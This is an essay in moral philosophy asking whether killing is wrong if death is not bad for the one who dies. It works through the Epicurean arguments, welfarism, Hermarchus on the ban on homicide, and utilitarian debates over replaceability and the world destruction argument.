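# Welfarism and the wrongness of killing: does it matter morally whether death is bad for the one who dies?

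## The question, and what is meant by welfare and wrongness

Most people would give death as a clear example of a misfortune and murder as a clear example of an immoral act. Jeff McMahan's *Preferences, Death, and the Ethics of Killing* (1992) starts from these examples and the obvious thought that killing is wrong at least partly because death is so bad for the victim. Epicureans, named after the ancient Greek philosopher Epicurus, deny that death is ever bad for the one who dies. If they are right, the obvious thought is false and something else must explain why killing people is wrong. Whether anything else can explain it depends on a second dispute, about how much of morality comes down to welfare, meaning how well a life goes for the one who lives it.

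Consider a hermit who lives in the mountains. He has no family or friends, and nobody knows he is there. He is content and would have stayed content for another forty years, but one night a stranger kills him in his sleep. He dies instantly and feels nothing. Nobody ever finds out, and the stranger never hurts anyone again.

The philosopher John Martin Fischer used a hermit like this one in a 2013 encyclopedia entry, which Futility Closet's *The Dark Side* (2016) quotes. Fischer cannot see what reason an Epicurean would have not to kill the hermit, and adds that if the killing gave you pleasure, an Epicurean would apparently have to say that you ought to do it. The second claim also assumes that the killer's pleasure counts in favour of the act. Even the weaker claim, that killing the hermit is permissible, is hard to believe. Grief, fear among the neighbours and the loss of a useful citizen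 all count against ordinary murders, but killing the hermit involves none of them.

Fischer also gives a case about prudence. You are standing on a railway track, and a fast train is coming that will kill you instantly and painlessly. The question is why you should step aside. The Epicurean argument is attractive because it promises to free people from the fear of death. But McMahan had already pointed out, in *Death and the Value of Life* (1988), that it also threatens beliefs people are less eager to give up, including the beliefs that killing is wrong and that suicide can be rational or irrational.

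### Death, dying and being worse off

"Death" can mean the process of dying, the event that completes it or the state of being dead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) separates these from one another and from whatever caused the death, such as an arrow. Nobody in this debate denies that dying can be terrible, but Epicureans do deny, as Jens Johansson explains, that the event that ends the process, and with it the person's life, can harm the person. The hermit has to die instantly and asleep because a slow or frightening death would harm him on anyone's view, and we could not then use the case to judge whether the event itself harms him.

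Both sides usually assume that a person ceases to exist at death, which philosophers call the termination thesis. Some philosophers reject it, such as Fred Feldman, who thinks that people go on existing for a time as corpses. Epicureans rely heavily on the thesis because their central idea is, very roughly, that after death there is nobody left for it to be bad for.

Something is *prudentially bad* if it is bad for a particular individual's welfare. An act is *morally wrong* if the agent ought not to do it. Either can seemingly occur without the other. A hiker who slips and breaks a leg suffers something prudentially bad, though nobody has done anything wrong. Someone who secretly reads a stranger's diary and never mentions it seems to do wrong, though the stranger's life may go no worse. Epicureanism is a claim only about prudential badness, so any conclusion it supports about what people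 may do requires a further argument.

There is also a difference between what is bad for someone and what is merely less good. The usual way to measure the prudential value of an event is to compare two complete lives, the one the person has if the event happens and the one the person would have had otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the formula for this view, comparativism, as

$$V(S,E) = IV(S,W_E) - IV(S,W_{\sim E}),$$

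where $V(S,E)$ is the value of event $E$ for subject $S$, and the two terms on the right are the intrinsic value of $S$'s life in the world where $E$ happens and in the nearest world where it does not. Intrinsic value is what something has for its own sake, as pleasure does on most views, and not because of what it leads to. Suppose that the hermit's life up to the night of the killing is worth 100 and that the next forty years would have added 60. His death then has a value for him of 100 − 160, or −60. A comparativist concludes that it is bad for him, and quite seriously so.

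But every quantity in the sum was positive. The hermit had a good life and would have had a longer good one, and nothing intrinsically bad happened to him. Aaron Smuts, a recent defender of Epicureanism, therefore denies that death is bad for the one who dies. According to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Is Death Bad or Just Less Good?* (2012), he holds that an event's effects make it bad only if they include something intrinsically bad, and death leads to no experiences. Death can still be less good than living on. Rainer Ebert goes further in *Good to Die*, arguing that death is almost always *good* for the one who dies, yet often less good than not dying.

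A stricter Epicurean rejects the subtraction, because after the killing there is no hermit to be 60 units short. On this view, his death is prudentially neutral in a sense that rules out even "less good". The difference between this verdict and Smuts's affects whether the argument about killing succeeds.

### Welfarism about value and about wrongness

"Welfarism" is a label for several doctrines. Keller's *Welfarism* (2009) calls it "neither consistently defined nor well understood". Holtug (2003), in *Welfarism*, finds that philosophers often conflate different definitions, and that no single definition captures all the intuitions behind the idea. Smuts notes that the label can cover views about what is good, which acts are right and what it is rational to do. The first two kinds of view are the ones that matter for the case of the hermit.

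Welfarism about value is a view about what makes one outcome better than another. Bramble, in *Welfarism*, states it in terms of possible worlds, by which he means complete histories of the universe: facts about how individuals fare in them fully determine which worlds are better. Welfarism about wrongness is a view about acts. Ng (1990), in *Welfarism and Utilitarianism*, gives a version on which the rightness or wrongness of anything ultimately depends only on its effects on individual utilities. He writes social welfare as a function of those utilities,

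$$w = w(u^1, u^2, \dots, u^n),$$

and leaves the function open. Utilitarianism is the special case in which $w$ is the plain sum.

One can accept the view about value without the view about wrongness. Someone might think that a world is better only if lives in it go better, and still think it wrong to break a promise when breaking it would do slightly more good. Getting from the first view to the second takes a further premise, usually consequentialism, the theory that only an act's contribution to the value of the world makes it right or wrong. Bramble accordingly treats utilitarianism as the combination of consequentialism and welfarism about value.

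Ng qualifies the simple formulation slightly because of cases about motive. One person makes great sacrifices to try to save a dying man, but ignorantly uses the wrong method and hastens his death. Another tries to kill for fun and accidentally does some good. Most people think better of the would-be rescuer. Ng therefore assesses motives separately and uses welfarism only to assess consequences. A welfarist could then call the hermit's killer vicious without objecting to the consequences of the killing.

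Bramble divides welfarism about value in two further ways. Pure welfarists count only how well off individuals are. If a torturer and a former prisoner are going to have welfare levels of 10 and 2, a pure welfarist who treats people impartially will not mind which of them gets the 10. Impure welfarists allow other facts about welfare to count, such as who deserves it or how evenly people share it, so they can say that the world is better if the prisoner gets the 10. (Not everyone would call this welfarism. Holtug notes that Shelly Kagan's definition shuts out anyone who values equality for its own sake.)

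The other division, between narrow and wide welfarism, concerns identity. On narrow welfarism, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists in both outcomes. Suppose a couple can conceive now and have a child with a decent life, or wait three months and have a different child with a better one. If the choice affects no one else's welfare, a narrow welfarist cannot say that conceiving now is worse, because neither child exists in both outcomes. On wide welfarism, lower welfare counts against an outcome no matter who has it, so waiting is better.

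### The argument

With these terms in place, the case of the hermit turns into a short argument.

1. The hermit's death is prudentially neutral. It is neither good nor bad for him and does not leave him worse off than he would have been, and nothing else about the killing affects his welfare.
2. The killing affects nobody else's welfare.
3. An act is wrong only if it makes someone worse off than they would otherwise have been.
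4. So killing the hermit is permissible.

The argument is valid. If killing the hermit were wrong, then by premise 3 it would make somebody worse off, but premise 1 rules out the hermit and premise 2 rules out everyone else. In symbols, with $H(a,x)$ for "act $a$ makes $x$ worse off", premise 3 is $\text{Wrong}(a) \rightarrow \exists x\,H(a,x)$, premises 1 and 2 together give $\neg\exists x\,H(a,x)$, and $\neg\text{Wrong}(a)$ follows.

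The argument also needs all three premises. If death does harm the hermit, the killing may be wrong because of what he loses. If he has a sister who will be worse off because she misses him, it may be wrong on her account. If acts can be wrong without making anybody worse off, it may be wrong for another reason, such as violating his rights, whether or not death harms him. Rejecting a premise blocks the argument but doesn't establish that the killing is wrong, because premise 3 gives only a necessary condition of wrongness. Someone who rejects a premise must still explain why it is wrong to kill hermits.

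The explanation that appeals to the sister gives the right verdict for what seems to be the wrong reason, since most people think the main objection to killing a man concerns the man himself. Philosophers say that we want a *victim-affecting* reason, a moral reason based on the interests of the one acted upon. The reason need only be *pro tanto*, meaning that it counts against killing but other reasons, such as self-defence, might outweigh it.

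If premise 1 said only that the death is "neither good nor bad", Smuts could agree with it, and the argument would have a gap. Such a death might still be less good than living on, and so leave the hermit worse off by comparison. Philosophical Disquisitions reports that Smuts uses this gap to suggest that people may have an obligation to prevent what is less good, even when it is not bad.

### Premise 3 and the wide welfarist

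A welfarist need not treat prudential and moral badness as equivalent, and many do not, so premise 3 is not a statement of welfarism. Philosophical Disquisitions comes close to presenting it as one when it remarks that the two kinds of badness are equivalent only for a welfarist.

Let $N$ be the total welfare of everyone except the hermit. Total welfare is $N + 100$ if the stranger kills him and $N + 160$ if not. A wide welfarist who ranks outcomes by total welfare will say that the killing makes the world worse by 60. If they also accept consequentialism, they will say that the killing is wrong, since the stranger could have left the hermit alone. This reasoning does not require that the hermit, or anyone else, is worse off. It appeals only to effects on welfare, so it fits Ng's definition of welfarism about wrongness, but it contradicts premise 3.

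An Epicurean might protest that this is incoherent, because the missing 60 units would have been the hermit's, and if living on would have been good for him, dying must be worse for him. This protest relies on what McMahan calls the Comparative View, which holds that if an event is good for someone, the alternatives are worse for that person unless some of them are at least as good. McMahan accepts this for ordinary choices, in which the person exists either way, but sees no reason to extend it to cases where the person exists in only one of the alternatives. He thinks coming into existence with a worthwhile life can be good for you, although never existing would not have been worse for you, because you would not have been there for it to be worse for. He treats continuing to exist in the same way. Death can then be bad in what he calls a quasi-impersonal way, because it excludes something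 that would have been good for a person, without being bad for that person.

McMahan offers this only as a fallback, since he thinks the Epicurean argument fails anyway. The fallback implies, as he acknowledges, that death is bad in the same way that it is bad when someone who would have had a good life never exists. This is awkward, because few people regard killing a hermit as comparable to declining to have a child. Still, the fallback is enough to show that one can accept welfarism without accepting premise 3.

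Premise 3 follows from narrow welfarism about value combined with the claim that an act is wrong only if it makes the outcome worse. If a wrong act must make things worse, and things are worse only if they are worse for someone who exists in both outcomes, then every wrong act leaves someone worse off. A narrow welfarist can still object to killing the hermit, because he exists in both the short history and the long one, and the long one may be better for him. The killing leaves nobody worse off only if an Epicurean view of death is added to the narrow view. A narrow welfarist can also reject the claim that an act is wrong only if it makes the outcome worse. Bramble mentions this option in connection with climate change, where a policy may alter who is born and so make none of the people born later worse off, but where a narrow welfarist might still call inaction wrong.

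### Who rejects which premise

The most common reply is to reject premise 1. On the deprivation account, death is bad for someone to the extent that it deprives them of a good future, and the hermit has lost forty good years. Many who say this also accept a harm-based account of killing, on which, other things equal, a killing is more wrong the more it harms its victim. McMahan uses that account to explain why killing an animal is usually less wrong than killing a person, because the animal loses less. Neither account includes premise 3. McMahan allows that other things affect how wrong a killing is, such as whether the killer intended the death or merely foresaw it, and he counts the violation of a victim's autonomy as a further harm. Those who think death is less good than continued life, but not bad, also reject premise 1 as worded above, though they are still Epicureans by the usual definition.

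Premise 2 is true of the hermit by stipulation, so one can dispute it only by doubting that such killings happen or that a moral theory should account for them. Utilitarians have often responded this way, pointing to the fear and insecurity that killing spreads. Those who add up total welfare can also reject premise 3, as the wide welfarist does.

Philosophers who ground the wrongness of killing in respect, rights or consent reject premise 3 for different reasons. They hold that the stranger wrongs the hermit by treating the hermit's life as the stranger's to dispose of, whatever the effect on anyone's welfare. Some also deny premise 1. In a thesis on permissible harm, Susanne Burri appeals to people's capacity to shape their own lives to explain both why death can be bad for them and why they should have the primary say over what others do to them. An Epicurean can also ground the wrongness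 of killing in rights, and Smuts mentions rejecting welfarism as one way to avoid the conclusion. Others argue that a killer who cannot rule out that death is a harm has a reason not to risk inflicting it, even if death turns out to be harmless. This also means rejecting premise 3, because the killing can then be wrong even if it leaves nobody worse off.

Some people are more certain that killing the hermit is wrong than they are of any of the premises, so they conclude that one of the premises must be false before they know which. Philosophical Disquisitions sets out a version of this reasoning that is directed at Epicureanism and rejects premise 1, the premise about death. But people could also keep the conviction that killing is wrong by rejecting premise 3, so the conviction alone is no reason to reject premise 1 instead. Epicurus is committed to the claim that death is nothing to the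 one who dies. Whether he is also committed to anything like premise 3 depends on what he and his followers said about justice and killing.

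## Ancient Epicureans on death and homicide

Epicurus, who taught in Athens until his death around 270 BCE, was a hedonist. He held that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself. He also thought that the fear of death spoils most people's lives. Little of his own writing survives. The texts that matter most here are the *Principal Doctrines*, a set of forty short maxims, and a letter to a follower named Menoeceus, which Diogenes Laertius copied into *Vitae philosophorum*, his collection of philosophers' lives. Two centuries later, the Roman poet Lucretius put Epicurus's philosophy into verse in *On the Nature of Things*.

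### Three arguments that death is nothing to us

Epicurus, in *Letter to Menoeceus*, tells his reader to get used to the belief that death is nothing to us, and gives a reason that has to do with experience:

1. Everything good or bad for a person lies in sensation.
2. Death is the end of sensation.
3. So death is neither good nor bad for the person who dies.

The claim about sensation comes from hedonism. Anyone who thinks a secret betrayal makes your life go worse, even if you never feel its effects, will reject that claim. The argument also relies on the claim that the dead feel nothing, but not on the termination thesis. Even if people go on existing for a while as corpses, as Feldman thinks, they have no sensations.

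But the argument is invalid as it stands. Voorhoeve (2018), in *Epicurus on Pleasure, a Complete Life, and Death*, points out that its premises establish only that death is not bad *in itself*. A hedonist can regret sleeping through a concert they would have loved, even though sleeping through it involves no pain. Bernard Williams thought that hedonism makes the conclusion about death harder to accept, because if life's pleasures are worth having, more of them should be better than fewer. Defenders of the deprivation account argue similarly.

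The letter also contains an argument that does not mention sensation. While we exist, Epicurus says, death has not come, and once it has come we do not exist. With the missing step filled in, the no-subject argument is:

1. Something can harm a person only at a time when the person exists.
2. While the person exists, death has not come, so it does not harm them then.
3. Once death has come, the person does not exist.
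4. So death never harms the person who dies.

This argument depends on the termination thesis but not on hedonism, so someone who values knowledge or friendship for its own sake could accept every step. Skrzypek (2024), in *Epicureanism and euthanasia*, separates two claims that the argument conflates: that a harm needs someone to suffer it, and that it needs a time at which they suffer it. He also addresses the suggestion that death harms us at the moment it happens. That moment is either the last one of life or the first one of being dead, and no one is both alive and dead at the same moment.

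Skrzypek extends the reasoning to comparisons. He says that a state of affairs can be better or worse for someone only if they exist in it, so death cannot leave them worse off than they would have been, nor can it benefit a patient in agony. The argument about the hermit depends on this strict kind of Epicureanism. A comparativist can reply that the hermit only has to exist in both complete histories, which he does.

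The symmetry argument comes from Lucretius, who calls the time before our birth a mirror of the time after our death:

1. The endless time before we were born was nothing to us.
2. Our non-existence after death does not differ from it in any way that matters.
3. So our non-existence after death should be nothing to us.

The time before birth and the time after death would not be alike without the termination thesis. Hedonism offers one explanation of why the time before birth was nothing to us, which is that we felt nothing then, but many people who are not hedonists are equally untroubled by it.

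*Epicurus on Death and the Duration of Life*, by Mitsis, argues that Lucretius uses the comparison between the time before birth and the time after death in two ways. Early in his attack on the fear of death, he uses it to show that being dead cannot hurt. In the passage about the mirror, he uses it to ask whether we have any reason to care how long we live. If we valued length for its own sake, we would regret being born late as much as dying early, and hardly anyone does.

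Thomas Nagel objected that nobody could have been born much earlier than they were, because anyone born much earlier would have been someone else. So a late birth, unlike an early death, does not deprive us of time we could have had. Mitsis replies with the case of a man who believes he is thirty, then learns that he is twenty-nine because his adoption agency made a mistake. He is still the same man, and he has lost a year of past life. Most people would mind this much less than learning that they were going to die a year early, or even a few weeks early. So Nagel's point about identity does not explain why we care so little about the past.

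Perhaps we are biased towards the future, and reasonably so. Derek Parfit imagined a patient who wakes up in hospital unsure whether he had ten hours of agonizing surgery yesterday or will have one hour of it today. He hopes it was the ten hours. Mitsis accepts that we feel this way about pain but denies that we do about things we never experience. You would presumably choose ten past episodes of secret admiration over one future episode if you would never hear about any of them. Death is not an experience either, so he thinks the bias gives us no reason to fear it. This inference is probably too hasty, since death prevents many experiences.

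The symmetry argument can also backfire, because someone who takes it seriously might start to dread both the time before birth and the time after death. Mitsis suggests that Epicurus would answer that it is rational to care only about what we can control, and that we control neither. That answer may console someone afraid of dying, but it helps less with killing, because the stranger had complete control over whether the hermit died that night.

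### The complete life

Epicurus had another way of denying that a longer life is better. He thought that pleasure has a limit, which we reach when we are free from bodily pain and mental distress. One of the *Principal Doctrines* states that "infinite time and finite time contain equal pleasure", if one measures pleasure's limits by reason. Another says that someone who understands this has a complete life and does not need infinite time. If that is right, a short life and a long life have the same value for the person who lives them, so death has a value of zero in the comparativist's terms, which fills the gap in the argument from sensation.

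Cicero found this absurd. If pleasure makes us happy, he said, we will surely be happier if it lasts longer. The modern scholars Anthony Long and David Sedley read Epicurus more mildly, as claiming only that a finite life can reach the same *level* of pleasure as an infinite one. Mitsis replies that on this reading a long happy life is still better than a short one, so Epicurus would have no grounds for saying that death takes nothing from a happy person.

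Voorhoeve tries to explain why death would not be bad for an Epicurean sage, someone who has achieved peace of mind. On his account, the sage's desire for more time is only conditional. She wants tomorrow to be pleasant if she is alive, but she does not want to be alive in order to enjoy it. Voorhoeve adds the premise that losing something is bad for a reasonable and well-informed adult only if it thwarts one of her desires. He concludes that death does not make the sage's life worse, because it thwarts none of her desires. He presents this view as being in the spirit of the texts and does not claim that Epicurus held it in detail.

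The argument covers only sages. Voorhoeve accepts that death can be bad for someone who would have achieved peace of mind had they lived longer. Philodemus, an Epicurean of the first century BCE, supports this view. He wrote that it is reasonable to want to live long enough to become wise, and that some people who die young die miserably because they did not. The wise, he wrote, walk around "already ready for burial". But Stephen Rosenbaum and Steven Luper think that an Epicurean cannot hold that a good life depends on having time to achieve something, since that would bring back the anxiety about death that Epicurus wanted to remove.

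O'Keefe (2011), in *Review of Philodemus, On Death*, imagines an aspiring Epicurean called Arnie who dies of cancer at twenty, a year before he would have become wise. His death seems to make his life worse than it would have been. But the no-subject argument applies to Arnie as much as to any sage. His death did not harm him while he was alive, and afterwards he no longer existed. O'Keefe concludes that Philodemus's concession seems inconsistent with that argument.

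The inconsistency matters for killing. If an Epicurean relies on the idea of a complete life, then only sages lose nothing when they are killed, and sages are rare. Killing Arnie would harm him, and killing the hermit might too, if his contentment was not the philosophical kind. To say that nobody loses anything, an Epicurean has to use the no-subject argument and disagree with Philodemus about the young.

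### Justice as an agreement

Epicurus still condemned injustice. In the translation that *Epicurus on Justice* reproduces, he calls justice "a pledge of mutual advantage" to stop people from harming one another. He holds that it is nothing in itself and exists only in people's dealings with each other. There is no justice or injustice towards animals that cannot make such agreements, or between peoples who could not or would not make them. In general, justice is the same for everyone, because it is a kind of mutual advantage, but what is just in one country may not be just in another.

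Lucretius describes how the agreements began. *The Origin of Justice* (Robitzsch 2024) divides Lucretius's history into three stages. At first people live alone, hunting and gathering, with no idea of a common good. Then fire, huts and family life make them softer and less self-sufficient, and neighbours agree not to harm one another and to protect women and children. Most people, but not all, keep these agreements. Finally, after an age of kings and feuds, people accept laws and punishments.

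Lucretius says that in the second stage people thought it right to pity the weak. Some scholars take this to show that compassion was a separate source of justice. Robitzsch disagrees. He thinks the agreement includes the weak because a community that protects them is more stable, and because anyone may become weak later.

### Hermarchus on the ban on homicide

Hermarchus, who succeeded Epicurus as head of his school, gave a fuller account of why communities ban homicide. Porphyry reports it in *On abstinence from animal food*, a third-century CE defence of vegetarianism, among the views he means to refute. Boyd argues in *Porphyry, De Abstinentia I 7–12* that Porphyry seems to have kept Hermarchus's actual words, because an "I" in the text must refer to Hermarchus.

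Hermarchus allows that people may be reluctant to kill each other partly because they are alike in body and soul. But he thinks the main reason the early lawgivers condemned homicide was that it did not serve human life as a whole. People who see this need no other reason not to kill. Those who cannot see it, or who forget it, need the threat of punishment. If everyone could see it and keep it in mind, there would be no need for laws.

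The advantage he describes is mostly defence. Early communities had to protect themselves against wild animals and hostile people, and killing members of one's own group weakened its defences. He explains the details of the law in the same way. Lawgivers punished even accidental homicide so that nobody could pass off a deliberate killing as an accident and so that people would take more care. They also required killers to purify themselves, which added an irrational dread to restrain people whom reasoning would not.

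Hermarchus applies the same reasoning to animals. Sheep and oxen are useful in moderate numbers but would eat what we need if we let them multiply, so the law lets us cull them. It lets us exterminate lions and wolves, which are no use in any number. Hermarchus says it would be good to extend justice to animals if we could agree with them not to kill each other, but they lack the ability to reason that such an agreement requires. McMahan explains the difference between killing animals and killing people partly by how much each loses, a comparison Hermarchus never makes.

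### What the agreement protects

An agreement not to harm one another seems to forbid killing only if killing harms someone. If death is nothing to the person who dies, it is not obvious why the agreement should cover homicide at all, let alone why homicide should be one of the main things the law forbids.

Part of the answer is that most killings hurt. Epicureans think that pain is bad, so they can object to stabbing someone for the same reason that they object to torturing them. This objection does not apply to the killing of the hermit, who felt nothing.

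Another possible reason to ban homicide is that people who expect their neighbours to kill them have no peace of mind, and a ban reassures them. But the ban then protects living people who worry that they may be next, and the hermit never worried. This explanation is also slightly awkward for Epicurus, who writes in the letter that it is foolish to fear something that will not hurt when it comes. If everyone took his advice, no one would need protection from the fear of being dead, though people would still have reason to fear injury and hunger.

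Epicureans prize security highly. Since they deny that death is bad for the one who dies, they cannot value security because it protects us from death, but they can value it because it lets us live without pain and anxiety. This gives each person a good reason to support the ban on homicide, but that reason concerns how people fare while they are alive.

Hermarchus relies most on the usefulness of other people. A dead neighbour cannot help to drive off wolves, so the loss falls on the surviving neighbours. Utilitarians would later make a similar point about the effects of a killing on survivors. Gordon Campbell thinks that the agreements in Lucretius were meant to restrain human violence, while Robitzsch thinks that they also committed people to defending one another against attack. On both readings the survivors benefit, but a hermit whom nobody knows about gives no one either kind of benefit.

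Finally, killing affects the killer's own welfare. Epicurus says that injustice is bad only because of the fear of being caught, not in itself. Someone who secretly breaks the agreement can never be confident of escaping, even after escaping a thousand times. Lucretius adds that people have given away old crimes by talking in their sleep or when delirious.

Stoic critics took this to mean that an Epicurean who was certain he would not be caught would commit any injustice that benefited him. Vander Waerdt argues that they misrepresented Epicurus, whose wise man will not commit injustice even secretly, because being just is in his own interest. An inscription by a later Epicurean, Diogenes of Oenoanda, suggests one way this could work. Diogenes says that people do wrong either from fear or for the sake of pleasures, and that those who understand desire, pain and death are just without needing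 laws or gods to frighten them. If he is right, believing that death is nothing to us makes people less likely to kill. This explains why a sage would not want to kill the hermit, but it does not identify anything the killing would do to the hermit.

None of these answers gives a victim-affecting reason against painless killing. They also do not commit Epicurus to premise 3 of the hermit argument, that an act is wrong only if it makes someone worse off. If an act is unjust because it breaks a useful agreement, it can be unjust even when the breach harms nobody. An Epicurean could therefore call the secret, painless killing of a fellow citizen unjust without saying that the citizen lost anything. But for Epicurus, injustice is bad only because of what it does to the unjust person's peace of mind, so a killer who somehow felt no fear would have no reason to care that the killing was unjust.

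The hermit may lack even this protection, because Epicurean justice exists only between people who have made an agreement. If he grew up in a town and then left it, the town's laws may still cover him. If he has always lived alone, he has no agreements with anyone, like Lucretius's first human beings, and killing him would not be unjust.

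## Utilitarian explanations of the wrongness of killing, from Bentham onwards

Utilitarians can object to killing the hermit even if he has never made an agreement with anyone. According to classical utilitarianism, associated with Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, an act is right if no available alternative would produce a greater balance of pleasure over pain, and wrong otherwise. The hermit's pleasures and pains count as much as anyone else's. But killing has no special status in this theory, so a utilitarian who thinks a killing was wrong has to show that the killer could have done something with better results.

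### Alarm, grief and other effects on the living

Bentham distinguished the harm a crime does to particular people, such as the victim and the victim's family, from the harm that spreads through the community. The wider harm consists of danger, since one crime makes others more likely, and the alarm people feel when they hear of the crime. He thought infanticide would not worry even the most timid person. Anyone old enough to hear about it is too old to be a victim, and so has no reason to fear for themselves.

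In *The Wrongness of Killing*, Ebert (2016) gives a longer list of bad effects that a utilitarian can cite. The victim may suffer pain and terror before dying. Friends grieve, dependants lose someone they relied on, and strangers feel less safe. The killer may suffer remorse and go to prison. The victim also misses whatever pleasure the rest of their life would have contained.

Only the last of these applies to the hermit. Alarm is an odd explanation in any case, because it depends on publicity. A murderer who hides the body well causes less alarm than one who leaves it in the street, but few people think this makes the murder less wrong.

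### A victim with 400 units to come

Suppose that a victim would have had 400 more units of welfare, and that killing them affects nobody else. Suppose also that the killer may be able to create a new person in the victim's place, who would have $r$ units over a whole life. If $T$ is the total welfare in the world when the killer kills and creates nobody, the options are worth

$$\text{spare: } T+400 \qquad \text{kill: } T \qquad \text{kill and replace: } T+r.$$

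On the total view, one should maximise the sum of welfare, whoever has it. Killing without replacement is wrong because it leaves total welfare 400 units lower than sparing the victim would. If the new person would have 400 units, killing and replacing is exactly as good as sparing the victim, so the killer may do either. If the new person would have 410, killing and replacing produces 10 more units than sparing the victim, so the killer is obliged to do it.

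Someone who counts only those who end up worse off ignores $r$, because nobody is worse off if the killer never creates the new person. The verdict then depends on whether death makes the victim worse off, which comparativists accept and strict Epicureans deny.

| View | No replacement | Replacement with 400 units | Replacement with 410 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | Wrong | Permissible | Required |
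| Only those worse off count, and death makes the victim worse off | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Only those worse off count, and death makes nobody worse off | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible |

The total view's conclusions about replacement assume that the killer cannot both create the new person and spare the victim. If both can live, the total is $T+400+r$, which is higher than under any other option, so the killing is wrong. A total utilitarian therefore has a reason to replace people only when the victim and the new person cannot both live.

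### Replaceability

A farmer with limited pasture may be in this position, since keeping a new animal can mean getting rid of an old one. In the National Humanities Center's *Taking Life* (2011), the philosopher Peter Singer discusses what he calls the replaceability argument. It assumes that we can make up for killing an animal by replacing it with another whose life will be as pleasant as the first animal's would have been. Singer says that people periodically revive the argument to defend eating meat, and mentions the writer Michael Pollan and the chef Hugh Fearnley-Whittingstall. (Whether death harms an animal is a separate dispute.)

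Singer thinks a hedonistic utilitarian's answer to the argument depends on whose good counts. Someone who holds the total view can accept the argument, since the replacement's pleasure counts too. On the *prior-existence* view, we should maximise only the utility of beings who already exist or will exist whatever we do. The replacement's 400 or 410 units then do not count, so killing the victim is wrong whether or not there is a replacement.

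A comparativist would reach the same verdicts, but the prior-existence view does not depend on comparativism. It requires us to add up the welfare of those who already exist, including the victim. The total is 400 units lower if the killer goes ahead, and even an Epicurean who denies that this makes the victim worse off can accept that. A prior-existence utilitarian can therefore condemn killing the hermit without deciding whether death was bad for him. They also don't have to compare killing him to declining to have a child, which was the awkward part of McMahan's fallback. However, they seem unable to object to conceiving a child who will be miserable, because that child does not exist yet.

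Singer once tentatively suggested combining the two views by applying the total view to sentient beings who are not self-conscious and the prior-existence view to those who are. This would make some animals, but not people, replaceable. *Peter Singer on Why Persons are Irreplaceable* (1995), by Ingmar Persson, records that Singer dropped the suggestion in the second edition of *Practical Ethics*.

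### Preferences about the future

Singer has also defended preference utilitarianism, the view that we should satisfy desires and not just produce pleasure. If a person wants to go on living, this counts heavily against killing them. A being with no idea of its own future has no such desire. Killing a person who wants to live thwarts that desire even if they never feel frustrated, so the explanation covers painless killings too. But Voorhoeve's Epicurean sage has only conditional desires about her future, so killing her in her sleep would apparently thwart none of her desires, and the explanation would not cover her case.

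In *Thou Shalt Sometimes Murder!*, Torbjörn Tännsjö doubts that preferences make much difference. He thinks the desires that matter are for things people want for their own sake, such as happiness, knowledge and friendship, and that people probably want to stay alive only to have such things. Even if someone did want life for its own sake, their other desires could outweigh that one.

Preferences do not solve the problem of replaceability on their own either. If we add up satisfied desires across everyone, including people we might create, a new person's satisfied desires can make up for the victim's thwarted ones. To block this, a preference utilitarian has to give special weight to desires that already exist.

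### Killing people to spare them pain

The victim in the example had a good future. Other problems arise when we count only suffering, or when the future is bad.

The philosopher Karl Popper proposed that we aim for the least avoidable suffering rather than the greatest happiness, a view now called negative utilitarianism. In *Negative Utilitarianism*, R. N. Smart (1958) replied by imagining a ruler with a weapon that can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Because everyone now alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying naturally, using the weapon would reduce suffering, so on Popper's principle the ruler ought to use it.

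Smart thought that ordinary murders raised the same problem. On this view, killing a man usually benefits him, because the toothache and illness ahead of him will usually outweigh "the brief misery of the stiletto in his back". His friends should be glad for him. If uncontrolled murder would lead to chaos, the state could license it. Popper had other principles, including one against tyranny, but Smart argued that these rest on the misery that tyranny eventually causes, which cannot occur if everyone is dead.

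Vinding (2015), in *The Harm of Death*, defends negative utilitarianism by appealing to the actual effects of killing. Dying usually hurts, and a failed attempt can leave someone disabled and miserable for years. The dead also cannot help reduce anyone else's suffering, and their families suffer without them. These are good reasons for a negative utilitarian not to kill people. But Smart stipulated that the weapon was instant and painless and left nobody to grieve, so Vinding's points about pain and survivors do not apply to his case.

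Smart thought that utilitarians who count happiness did better, since they can condemn using the weapon because many of the lives it would destroy contain happiness. Henson argued in 1971 that they faced a similar problem. As Ebert sets out his reasoning, if we kill someone painlessly, the rest of their life contains no pleasure and no pain, so it scores zero. If we let them live and they have slightly more pain than pleasure, it scores less than zero. So, unless others would miss them too much, we ought to kill them to spare them even moderate unhappiness. Henson assumed that this was true of one person in two, which he thought was optimistic. He called the result "a sort of cancerous euthanasia". He thought the problem was even worse for those who want to maximise *average* happiness, because killing anyone below the average raises it, and then someone else is below the average.

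L. W. Sumner replied that Henson had left out most of the options. A utilitarian has to compare killing an unhappy man with everything else they could do for him, including befriending him. If they can make him happy, that is better than killing him.

Ebert thinks this reply works for most people but not for everyone. He imagines Susan, who has a few months to live and a rare disease whose pain doctors cannot control. Nobody can make her remaining life pleasant on balance, but she wants to live it and would fight anyone who tried to kill her. A utilitarian can still say killing her would be wrong, because her family would grieve and the public would be frightened. But on this account Susan's own welfare counts in favour of killing her, and the only reasons against it are other people's grief and fear.

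### Destroying the world and replacing it

The replaceability argument can be extended to more than one victim. Jamieson (1984), in *Utilitarianism and the morality of killing*, described an argument that a total utilitarian cannot object to painlessly killing everyone now alive if equally happy people take their place. If eight billion people each have 400 units of welfare to come, and the same number of newcomers would each have 410, replacing everyone produces a gain of 80 billion units.

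Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, points out that philosophers still cite Smart's ruler against negative utilitarians but barely mention Jamieson's version. He thinks this is unfair. Traditional utilitarians must also approve of killing everyone in some circumstances, such as when the future would otherwise contain more misery than happiness. They must approve of it even in a paradise without suffering, if slightly happier beings would replace the inhabitants. Some replacements are a problem only for traditional utilitarians. If the new beings would have much more pleasure than we do but also somewhat more pain, a traditional utilitarian must support the replacement, while a negative utilitarian will oppose it.

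Both traditional and negative utilitarians can reply that killing everyone is unlikely to be the best option in practice. Knutsson doubts that this reply favours traditional utilitarianism. Wiping out humanity might leave more room for wild animals that suffer, for instance, so negative utilitarians also have reasons not to do it. Both can also say that we should raise people to be incapable of such killing. But on either theory, the killing is still right if it would have the best results, even if a well-raised person would refuse to do it.

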